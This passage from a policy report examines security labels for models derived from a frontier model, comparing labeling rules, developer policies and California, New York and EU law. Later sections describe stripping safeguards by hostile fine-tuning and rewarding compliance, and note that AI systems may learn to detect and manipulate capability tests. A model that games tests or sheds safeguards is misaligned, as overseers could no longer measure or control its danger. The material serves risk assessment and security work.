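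Under a *measured capability* rule, a model's label depends on its results in tests of dangerous abilities, whatever its origin. The label therefore reflects the harm a thief could do with the model. Equally dangerous models get equal protection, and a developer can sell a harmless student model even if its teacher was dangerous.

Labeling by *content* means the label depends on what somebody could learn from the file, such as personal data from the training set, the model's design or its developer's training methods. A model too weak to help an attacker can still reveal a hospital's patient data or a design that took years to work out.

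*Inherit, then review* starts with the inherited label and lets a reviewer lower it on evidence. The best argument for it is that publishing a dangerous student does far more damage than withholding a harmless one. Suppose publishing a student would earn $5 million if it is harmless and cause $1 billion of damage if it isn't. Publishing is then worthwhile on average only if the chance that the student is dangerous is below about 0.5 per cent. Hardly any untested file related to F would meet that standard.

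### Ten artefacts under four rules

The table shows how these rules apply to the ten-artefact example. The assumptions are that F is above a threshold for help with biological weapons, that every model without F's weights is well below it, and that F's internal design is secret. The dataset holds only the kind of answers customers can already buy.

| Artefact | Always inherit | Measured capability | Content | Inherit, then review |
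|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | High | High | High | High |
| P, the public text | Low | Not a model | Low | Low |
| O, the open model | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 4-bit copy | High | High | High | High |
| Fine-tune | High | High | High | High |
| Merge | High | High | High | High |
| Dataset | High | Not a model | Low | High |
| Student | High | Low | Low | Low, after tests |
| Grades | High | Not a model | Low | Low, after a check |
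| Retuned O | High | Low | Low | Low, after a check |

Six artefacts get the same label under every rule that gives them one: F, the 4-bit copy, the fine-tune and the merge are High, and P and O are Low. The labels differ between rules for the dataset, the student, the grades and the retuned O, none of which contains any of F's weights. A developer can therefore label most files that contain a frontier model's weights without choosing between the rules.

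A badly damaged copy would be an exception. A crude 2-bit version of F might fail every capability test while its file still revealed F's design and perhaps some memorised text. That copy would be labelled Low if the label followed measured capability, but High if it followed content.

The disagreement about the student probably costs the most money, because a High label would keep the student off customers' phones. The right label also varies between students. The "always inherit" rule gives the same label to DeepSeek-R1's smallest student, which scored little better than guessing on hard science questions, and to one with 32 billion weights, which came close to its teacher in competition mathematics.

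The dataset is hard to label because its effect depends on which model is trained on it. O is a small model, so even if it learns little from F's answers, a larger one might learn much more. A content review would find nothing secret in any single answer. Under "inherit, then review", the dataset stays High for now because it is a large collection made for training.

A list of passes and fails for 10,000 answers holds at most 10,000 bits, about as much as half a page of text, so a reviewer could clear it quickly. If F had also written comments explaining what was wrong with O's answers about viruses, the grades might also be High under the content rule.

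### Ancestry needs a first label

The "always inherit" rule can only pass on a label that already exists. If F's developer trained it only on public text, the join of its training data's labels would be Low, so whoever labelled F High must have judged it by its capability or its content.

The same gap appears with unrelated models. Suppose a second company trains a model, G, on public text, and G is as capable as F. Labeling by ancestry would make G Low and F's weakest student High, although a thief would much rather have G.

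An ancestry rule also needs accurate lineage records, and a product's name may not identify the model that produced an answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 handed certain requests, including some about model distillation, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A company that collected answers from "Fable 5" could have trained its student model partly on answers from Opus 4.8. The lineage record would need to identify the weights that produced each answer.

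Narrowing the rule so that labels pass only through weights would allow the most capable students to be released untested, because a large student can keep most of its teacher's skill without any of the teacher's weights. In the example, the narrower rule would clear all four disputed artefacts.

### Covered models and capability thresholds

The draft SL5 standard labels models by capability, since its "covered models" are those that pass a threshold. Each organisation sets its own threshold, so two companies could give equally capable models different labels. A company could also change a model's label by moving the threshold.

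The draft has no specific rule for derived checkpoints, but its network design implies a default. Thiergart and colleagues want "weight enclaves" to house fine-tuning and any other work that needs direct access to a covered model's weights. These enclaves are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Engineers would therefore make any 4-bit copy, fine-tune or merge of F inside an enclave, and the limit on outgoing data would make it hard to move out.

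Lower-risk models run outside the enclaves but inside the isolated network. In one of the draft's examples, a covered model sends out a plan for an experiment, and less capable models carry it out. F's student could run there too, which would give it a level between High and Low. The draft doesn't explain how a developer should show that a model is lower-risk. The government security catalogue it builds on mentions "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" for changing labels, but the draft adds no guidance about them. Later versions may fill the gap, since the draft is a first version limited to measures that take years to prepare.

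Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also uses capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that can help people with basic technical training make existing kinds, and the other covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to invent new ones. The remaining two thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. None of these definitions depends on a model's ancestry, and the policy has no specific rule for quantized, fine-tuned, merged or distilled versions.

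It comes closest in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. Under these recommendations, the developer of a model that can help invent new weapons or automate research should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". F's risk therefore includes whatever a thief could do by fine-tuning it.

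Anthropic also expects to assess similar models together if it can justify the grouping, but the policy doesn't define "similar". Grouping F with its 4-bit copy would be easy to justify, but grouping F with its student would be harder.

The policy's reporting rules could miss some derived checkpoints. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover every model it has released to the public. They must also cover a model used only by its staff if that model's risks of sabotage or automated research are significantly greater than those of models in earlier reports. An internal fine-tune of F that was better only at virology wouldn't meet that condition. Anthropic might still guard the file closely, but the policy wouldn't require a report on it.

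The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy would have covered some fine-tuned models. It required the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements made after the original training. It also redefined Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", which had described both models and safeguards, to describe only safeguards, so that the company could match protections to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model.

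Anthropic's published assessments compare models by ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, but Anthropic still tested its risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed and which Opus 5 does not exceed overall. The stronger model's assessment sets a rough upper limit on the weaker one's risk, much as if the weaker model had inherited it, whether or not the two are related. That limit could be wrong if the weaker model were better at one dangerous task.

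### One model, two products

A developer can offer the same weights under different rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need the model's abilities in those fields for legitimate work can apply for Mythos.

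Since Fable and Mythos use the same model, the products must differ in what surrounds it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards of this kind for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Separate language models read each request and answer, and block dangerous material about biological weapons. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable would have the weights behind Mythos, without the safeguards.

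The weights therefore need one label, based on what the model can do without safeguards, while the rules on use can differ between customers. The developer can let a trusted biologist query Mythos without letting them download it. It can also change a rule on use within a day if it finds a problem, but it cannot control how a thief uses stolen weights.

Testing a product instead of its weights can produce the wrong label. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes a comparison that Anthropic published for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two had identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

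The error can be larger on dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its safeguards did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on hacking would largely have measured Opus 4.8. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested F's student through a phone app with all its filters on, then published the weights without them.

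### Abilities that tests miss

Tests on bare weights can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of its policy, including capability tests that left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability, but such techniques can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts, a user who can recognise a correct solution will get one from ten independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time.

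When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not established whether the model needed stronger protections, and it noted that such judgements take longer as models approach a threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic also warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some model gets the wrong label. Suppose a model is Low if it answers fewer than 50 of 100 questions correctly, and twenty fine-tunes of F would each average 60. On a new set of questions, each fine-tune has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring below 50. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is nearly 30 per cent. A developer that judged every file only by its latest score would eventually give a Low label to a model that should be High.

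Ancestry is useful evidence of a model's ability. If nineteen fine-tunes of F score around 60 and one scores 48, a reviewer should suspect bad luck or a faulty test before concluding that the ability has gone. The same score from an unrelated small model would be much more believable as a sign of low ability.

Another weakness of labeling by measured capability is that each file is assessed separately. An adapter for F can't do anything alone, so it has no capability to measure, but publishing it alongside the full fine-tune would reveal F.

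### Secrets other than capability

Developers also want to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's work on model weights to these secrets. They report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with methods two years ahead of a rival's would need only an eighth of the computing power:

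(1/2)^(24/8) = 1/8

Stealing training methods could be worth more than stealing a model, because the thief could use them to train many models. Some insights might also make dangerous abilities easier to develop.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for insights, separate from the five for weights. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers mainly wanted the weights. But the levels are not fully independent, because weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Protecting an insight therefore starts with adequately protecting the models that use it.

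This affects small models more than large ones. Suppose researchers test a new design in a model with 100 million weights before using it in F. The small model can barely write a paragraph, so it rates Low on measured capability. If its file reveals the new design, the content rule makes it High. A student built on O's public design wouldn't expose F's design in this way, even if it were far more capable than the small model.

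Other documents also separate know-how from weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included restricting staff access to training techniques and hyperparameters (settings engineers choose before training). Its 2025 report on Opus 4 focused on weights and left other intellectual property to the company's wider security programme. Thiergart and colleagues list AI research and software as separate assets, and would apply different building standards depending on whether a site must protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

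A label with compartments could record these concerns separately:

| File | Possible label |
|---|---|
| F | {biology, design} |
| F's fine-tune on hospital records | {biology, design, patients} |
| Researchers' small test model | {design} |
| O fine-tuned on hospital records | {patients} |
| F's weak student | { } |

The join is the union of the sets, as in Denning's example of medical and financial records. A reviewer could remove "patients" after a fine-tune with strong differential privacy and leave "biology" and "design" in place. The developer wouldn't have to choose between capability and content for the whole file. Each entry would still need its own evidence, which is hard to get for content.

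Someone who runs a model needs to know its layout, so a reviewer can usually assume that the file reveals the design. Memorised text is much harder to find, as the GPT-4o experiment with *Coraline* showed. Training methods fall in between, because some leave traces in the weights and others may not. Under a strict content rule, reviewers would therefore be unable to label many files with confidence.

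It may also protect the wrong thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that insights can leak through casual conversations, conference talks and screens visible to visitors. Guarding a small test model for years after its design has appeared in a conference talk achieves little. A content label should be removed once the secret is public, even though the file hasn't changed.

### The marginal view

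Another argument is that a model needs little secrecy if it is no more capable than models anyone can download, because a thief would gain nothing new by stealing it. By this standard, many student models would need little secrecy, whatever their ancestry. Labels could also be lowered as open models improved, much as old government records are declassified after a set period.

It is hard to choose which model to compare a new one with. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous skill, and developers agree that another 2 points make no practical difference. One developer publishes a model that scores 52, the next compares its own model with that one and publishes at 54, and so on. After ten releases the best open model scores 70, although each increase seemed negligible.

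A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses, as an example, what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. By contrast, the company's 2025 standard for safeguards compared a model's help with that of "other available tools", a baseline that rises as those tools improve. But under a fixed baseline, F would still be High even if every rival's published model could one day do what F does, and keeping it secret would then achieve very little.

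The marginal view can also reward leaks. If a company distils F without permission and publishes the student, the developer could point to that student as a reason to guard F less. The argument covers only capability, so the existence of other models that are equally good at biology does not protect hospital patients whose records a model may reveal.

Anthropic's policy allows marginal arguments under certain conditions. If the company judges that AI systems like its own are creating high risks across the industry, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and protections with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a risk report. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,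 must approve it too. Anthropic must still acknowledge the absolute risk.

The company justifies this approach by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That is a serious argument about whether to build a model, but a much weaker reason to relax security on one, because guarding a checkpoint is far less of a burden than stopping work and doesn't hold back the developer's research in the same way.

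### Starting High and lowering on evidence

The "Inherit, then review" rule uses the same capability tests and content checks as the other rules. Unlike them, it keeps the file at High if nobody has run the tests and checks yet or if the results are unclear.

Anthropic handled Opus 4 in a similar way. It applied stronger protections because it could not rule out the need for them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had not come near the threshold when tested. Opus 4's provisional label came from its test results and not from a parent model, but the same reasoning suits a derived checkpoint, because having F as a parent is a good reason for being unable to rule out danger.

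The rule fails if the reviews don't work. If they are too slow, files stay High and the rule becomes "always inherit", as has happened with many government documents. If a company wants to sell its student models quickly, reviewers may approve them on weak evidence. A developer also needs a way to raise labels, because merging or fine-tuning Low models can produce a High one, and a rule that only allows downgrades would leave it labelled Low.

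Even so, this is the best of the four rules for confidentiality. It can release a weak student, which the "always inherit" rule can't, and it doesn't treat one low score as proof that F's abilities are gone. It also needs fewer reviews than it might seem. In the ten-artefact example, the 4-bit copy, fine-tune and merge would normally stay High without a review. A single standing decision could cover pass-or-fail grades and models retuned in response to them. That leaves the student, which needs thorough tests, and the dataset, which needs them only if the developer wants to move it out of protected storage.

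## How have lawmakers treated models made from other models?

Laws on advanced AI give companies duties, such as testing a model, publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, rather than assigning secrecy labels. But legislatures still have to define which models these duties cover, including whether they cover copies of a model, versions trained further and new models trained on its outputs. Most definitions so far depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In California and New York, the usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

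Three files from the ten-artefact example show how the definitions differ. Suppose F took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and cost $300 million, or $1 million per 10²⁴ operations. O, the small open model, took 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

| File | Operations needed to make it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of F | Very few | Very little |
| Light fine-tune of F | 10²² | $10,000 |
| Student, made by training O on F's text | 10²⁴ | $1 million |

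### SB 1047 and its derivatives

The most detailed treatment of derived models is in a bill that never became law, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. Its main duties applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", which could be

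- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that somebody had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software.

A fine-tune that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million was a new covered model.

Below the cut-off, the original developer was responsible for modified versions of its model. It had to address the risks of later modifications in its tests, and it could not release the model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Above the cut-off, whoever did the fine-tuning became a developer with the same duties.

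An earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's training compute. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, that draft also would have required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had crossed it. For F, a quarter would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A fixed number is easier to apply, because nobody needs to know how much compute F took, but it doesn't scale with the original model's size.

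The final text counts a fine-tune as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which buys 10²⁵ operations at F's prices. Under a literal reading, the light fine-tune is neither a derivative nor a new covered model, which looks like a drafting mistake. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024), a law firm's summary of the July version, describes derivatives as including fine-tunes below 3 × 10²⁵ operations and mentions no minimum cost.

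The gap might even have included some 4-bit copies. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data, which more careful quantization methods arguably do when they use calibration data. A carefully rounded copy might therefore not have counted as a derivative, even though a crudely rounded one clearly would have. A court would probably have avoided such an unreasonable result.

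SB 1047's security requirements came close to the "always inherit" rule. The bill would have required developers to protect a covered model and all the derivatives they controlled against theft, with protections suited to the covered model's risks. F's 4-bit copy would therefore have needed security appropriate to F, whatever the copy's own test results.

SB 1047 would not have covered the student, because it is not a copy of F and its own training was far too small to make it a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A capable student is a good example of the models he was worried about, but the law he signed a year later doesn't cover students either.

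### SB 53 and the running total

California's replacement, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no category for derivatives. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

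For example, a model whose initial training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold. If its developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model. Counting the total stops a developer from avoiding the law by splitting its training into stages.

F's 4-bit copy and light fine-tune are both frontier models under this definition, since F's original training counts towards their totals. But not everybody who makes such a model has duties, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, an outsider who spent $10,000 on fine-tuning F would produce a frontier model but would not be a frontier developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise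 materially modify frontier models to check whether they come within these definitions.

F's own developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it.

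SB 53 requires less security than SB 1047 did. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard. SB 1047 made the theft of a derivative's weights a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose 4-bit copy of F was stolen might have nothing to report under that heading until someone was injured or killed.

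The student is again outside the law, because its total is only 7 × 10²⁴ operations, including O's original training. F's compute doesn't count, since nobody modified F to make the student. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes recommendations by the Frontier Model Forum for this kind of omission, which it calls the "distillation loophole", and the same reasoning applies to SB 53. California's legislators knew that a threshold based on size could miss dangerous models. Their findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

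### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to cover distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, or one produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The Act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". It therefore covered a student only if the student was trained in this way and had capabilities close to the larger model's. It would not have covered F's weakest students, or a small model as capable as F but with no connection to it.

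The definition left a lot out:

- It set no standard for "similar". DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-weight student kept roughly nine tenths of its teacher's scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and a court could have gone either way.
- It covered only supervised learning. The retuned O, which F influenced only through its grades, would not have counted.
- It covered only one generation. The teacher had to qualify by its own training, so a student of a student was free.

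The $5 million minimum was probably the biggest limit. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If Epoch AI is right that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, one pass through them for a student with 32 billion weights needs

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

which costs less than $1,000 at F's prices. The Act counted only the compute in a model's "final training run". If that meant the distillation alone, somebody could make a strong student from an existing open model for a tiny fraction of the minimum.

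The clause would therefore have caught few models at first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, put the number in mid-2025 at probably zero, though he relied on an estimate from one of OpenAI's models. One of his readers defended the minimum, arguing that without it, an intern's distillation project costing a few hundred dollars could create a new frontier model.

The Act's duties also applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that legislators included distillation so that the rules would cover a company like DeepSeek. But DeepSeek would also have had to meet the $100 million threshold, so it is unclear whether the clause would have covered the company.

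Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She signed the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on 27 March 2026. It drops the distillation clause and copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul's published reasons don't mention distillation. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments were meant to address this by bringing New York into line with California. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said the governor's proposal "let China off the hook". That seems exaggerated, given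 how little the clause would have caught.

The December version also required developers to describe how they would test whether others could modify a frontier model, or use it to create another one, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped that requirement, although developers may still choose to run those tests. Congress could override both states' laws, as the White House has urged it to do.

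### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider too. The Act doesn't specify when that happens, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the European Commission filled the gap with guidelines in July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission presumes such a change if

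compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

For F, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or $100 million of fine-tuning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that those making small modifications shouldn't have to meet all of a provider's obligations.

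A company that modifies F may not know how much compute it took to train F. Freshfields explains that if the company can't estimate the figure either, it should set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For F, this fallback is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, thirty times lower than the threshold based on F's actual compute. The rule can therefore become much stricter for a developer's customers if the developer doesn't disclose its compute.

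The fraction applies only to outsiders. If F's own developer fine-tunes F, the result is legally still the same model, however much compute it uses. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes all such later development as part of one "lifecycle". An outsider that exceeds the fraction becomes the provider of a new model, but its obligations cover only what it changed.

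The one-third rule can miss a large change when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add fine-tuning worth 30 per cent of F's original compute, none exceeds the threshold, yet the final model has been trained with 90 per cent more compute than F. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the fraction is only an indicator, but someone would first have to notice the combined total.

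The result for the student is stranger. Its weights began as O's, so the relevant original model is O. A third of O's compute is 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the student took 10²⁴, so whoever made it has not become the provider of a new model. The 3 × 10²⁶ operations that went into F aren't counted, even though any dangerous new ability would have come from F.

These rules may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans. The Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify the AI Act, became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office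 expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026.

### Export controls and model theft

An American export rule was the closest any of these governments came to a secrecy label for weights. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, creating export category 4E091, which restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the weights were published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

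The exemption for published weights made sense, since an export licence can't keep a file from people who can download it. It also meant that a file's status could change while the file stayed the same, as with a government secret that appears in a newspaper.

Congress has since turned to distillation. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill would require the government to assess attacks that extract a model's abilities and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The bill targets companies that distil a model without permission, whereas the other laws attach duties to models.

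The bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of a service's terms of use. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but considers that definition too broad. The Institute for Law & AI similarly objects that the concept of theft has no limit if it includes every breach of terms. The institute also thinks existing trade-secret law is very unlikely to cover distillation as the developers describe it.

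A student model's label should not depend on whether its maker breached F's terms. An authorised customer and an impostor could buy identical answers from F and train identical student models. Both models can do the same harm, even though it may be right to punish only the impostor.

### Three files under five sets of rules

The table assumes that F's own developer makes all three files and releases them in the places concerned.

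| Rules | Status in December 2026 | 4-bit copy | Light fine-tune | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Derivative of F | Probably meant to be a derivative, but the text omits it | Outside |
| SB 53 | In force | Frontier model | Frontier model | Outside |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 version | Replaced | Frontier model | Probably a frontier model | Outside, because it cost less than $5 million |
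| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier model | Frontier model | Outside |
| EU guidelines | In use | Same model as F | Same model as F | Modified version of O |

The rules for F almost always cover the two files that contain F's weights, which agrees with the technical evidence, but they never cover the student. A more expensive student would have been covered only under the December version of the RAISE Act, and only if its abilities were similar to F's.

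The rules differ more on heavy fine-tuning. If another company used 5 × 10²⁵ operations and $50 million to fine-tune F, SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new covered model and the company as its developer. Under the EU's guidelines, the company would still be well below the threshold. SB 53 counts the result as a frontier model, but probably doesn't make the company a frontier developer, since it used only half the necessary compute itself.

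These differences are mostly about who has to do the paperwork. A security label shouldn't depend on that, because a stolen fine-tune of F is equally useful to the thief whether F's developer or the fine-tuner is legally responsible for it.

Compute thresholds also measure the effort that went into a change, which can be a very bad guide to its effect. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, but the EU would presume a significant change to F only after about $100 million of work.

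If somebody uses very little compute to change F, the result probably still has most of F's abilities and should keep F's label. Using a lot of compute doesn't justify a lower label, because further training often makes a model more capable. A developer could therefore use a threshold like SB 1047's to decide which fine-tunes need a fresh assessment for new dangers, while keeping every fine-tune at F's label or higher in the meantime.

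New York's abandoned clause is a better template for labeling the student because it depended on both a model's origin and its abilities. A developer that adapted the clause for labels would need to reverse the burden of proof. New York's attorney general, who enforced the Act in court, would presumably have had to show that a student's abilities were similar to its teacher's. Under "inherit, then review", the student stays High until the engineer who wants a lower label shows that the two models' abilities are not similar.

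## How could a developer test, approve and record a downgrade?

Suppose the team that trained O on F's text asks to relabel the resulting student from High to Low, so that it can run on customers' phones. The student has 20 billion weights and takes up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It is kept in the same guarded enclave as F.

Once the file is on phones, some customer will copy it, so the team is in effect asking to publish it. Public evidence about such decisions comes from developers that have released model weights and covers only parts of the process. The other steps are proposals based on security standards and research into distillation and fine-tuning.

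| Step | Who decides | Main evidence | Likely mistake | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the request | Records officer | Training logs | A missing ancestor | Proposal |
| Attack the file | Testers outside the team | Scores after hostile fine-tuning | Too weak an attack | Practice before some public releases |
| Approve | Two people outside the team | The test report | Giving in to pressure to ship | Established control, but its use for downgrades is a proposal |
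| Record | Registry staff | A signed entry | A converted file loses its label | Signing is a standard recommendation, but label records are a proposal |
| Move in stages | The same two approvers | Use at each stage | Moving too early | Practice before some public releases |

### The request

In its request, the team should identify one exact file, state where the file will go and list everything that went into it. A records officer then checks that list against the training logs. Omitting an ancestor could be a serious mistake, because Lee and colleagues found that a student's starting weights can matter even when its behaviour looks safe. If this student had started as a copy of F instead of O, the officer should probably stop the request there.

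The officer should also ask whether the file needs to move at all. Tinker is a service that lets researchers train and run a model without direct access to its weights. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that AI companies could use such services to reduce the number of people and AI systems with access to sensitive weights. A team that only wanted to experiment with the student could do so through such a service while the file stayed in the enclave. Phones need the file itself, so this request goes on to testing.

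### Testing what an attacker could make of it

Anyone with a copy of the student can train it further, so testing it unmodified may greatly understate the danger. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open release. The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the model developer Z.ai, recommends testing for what a well-resourced attacker could extract. Most users lack the skills for such an attack, but one capable team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

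The tester also has to fine-tune the student for long enough. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why defences against hostile fine-tuning erode under continued training, assumes that the attacker controls the data, the training objective and the number of steps. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent. A tester should therefore measure both compliance and competence, and report how much training the student withstood, because a student that is still safe after 100 steps may not be safe after more.

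OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like these from scratch but could train one a good deal further. Wallace and colleagues took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, further with OpenAI's own training system.

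The researchers trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model could still answer hard science questions. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. Some of this material was laboratory protocols in which the model had to find errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

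The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold (unrelated to the High label in this example). The biology tests also included three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, sometimes within the noise |
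| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights.

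The released model scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A reviewer who had tested only the released version would have recorded a perfect safety result.

### How far to trust such a test

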